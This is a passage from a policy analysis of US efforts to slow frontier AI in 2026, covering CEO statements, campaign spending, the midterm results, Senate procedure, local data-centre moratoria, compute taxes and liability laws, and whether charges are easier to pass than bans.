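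On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing", and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the statements Berkowitz quotes mentions a tax or liability. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei argues that the United States should slow down by no more than the length of its lead over China, which would also limit how high a tax he could accept for this purpose.

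AI companies and investors have also funded election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money could hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes a poll in which voters viewed AI money more negatively than support from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. In North Carolina, one advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI campaign committee.

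### What the midterms changed

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates these advertisements cost $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it had reason to stress the trend. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption, and some candidates called for pauses on data centres. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, reports that the Pennsylvania Democrat Paige Cognetti compared data centre companies to earlier firms that "left us with their mess to clean up".

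Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The AI newsletter Transformer concludes that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). The election is therefore weak evidence that voters want a compute tax or a ban on frontier training.

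The new majority can investigate AI companies without President Trump's agreement, but a federal tax, liability law or moratorium needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing AI because China could gain an advantage. His officials already speak in favour of liability, so he might be more willing to sign a narrow liability bill on rogue agents than a tax meant to slow the whole industry.

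Senate rules give a tax one advantage over a ban. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a process called budget reconciliation allows a simple majority to pass a tax. Bans and liability rules generally don't qualify, because any effect they have on the budget is incidental. A tax so high that nobody paid it could be disqualified for the same reason.

### Data centre bans and the costs already in force

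The clearest bans so far are local. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents fought a proposed 440-acre site. DeKalb County, Georgia, also paused new projects. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill. Bills for a national moratorium had little momentum in June, according to Roll Call.

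Opposition to data centres has kept growing. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported an increase among likely voters in July, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes rising concern about AI's effect on the environment. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries. If he is right, some people who support a moratorium might be just as satisfied with a tax that paid for jobs.

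Local moratoria do little to slow frontier AI, because a company can build in the next county. Suppose a developer planned to have 4 gigawatts of computing capacity and a moratorium blocked 1 gigawatt of it. If the developer's capacity were growing fourfold a year, it would be about two and a half months behind until it found a replacement site.

Congress has enacted no tax on compute or tokens. The president's chip tariff is in force, but it exempts chips for American data centres. Chicago taxes rented cloud computing to raise revenue, and the rate was 11 percent in 2025. Minnesota began charging its largest data centres an annual fee of up to $5 million in 2025, but the same law extended their sales tax exemption for equipment.

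Tax breaks of that kind still make AI cheaper to develop. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that was for AI. Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Ending such an exemption would raise costs slightly without requiring a new tax. If servers are 60 percent of a data centre's cost, a 6 percent sales tax on them would delay a developer with a fixed budget by about nine days.

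Some liability rules have passed too. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One stops companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, and the other lets people sue if they are hurt because a companion chatbot lacked required safeguards. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. All three mainly concern products that people use, so they put little pressure on research.

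### Are prices easier to pass than bans?

Supporters of charges argue that companies will fight a charge less hard than a ban because they can pay it and carry on. US chip export policy fits this argument, since the government went from blocking Nvidia's H20 sales to China to allowing them in return for a share of the revenue. Maine's veto fits as well, since a fee would have let the paper mill project go ahead.

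But companies accept a charge more easily when it is too small to change their plans. Amodei's 3 percent tax would delay Anthropic's research by only about four weeks, even if the whole tax came out of R&D compute. Nobody has shown that a tax high enough to cause a one-year delay would meet less resistance than a ban. Rounds opposes AI taxes because they might slow development.

The opposing argument is that people turn against a cost once they have to pay it, while a ban is simpler to explain. Canada's fuel charge fits this pattern, but voters in Washington State kept their carbon price. People are angry about data centres partly because they see or expect higher electricity bills. When a town refuses a data centre, its residents avoid that cost and the company bears most of the loss.

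So far, the record supports the second argument, but only for data centres. Local governments have stopped construction for months at a time, while no American legislature has banned the training of frontier models or passed a tax large enough to slow a frontier developer. A training ban would also become much less simple once legislators had to write it. Residents can point to a building they don't want, but a law against superintelligence would need a legal definition of it and probably a compute threshold.
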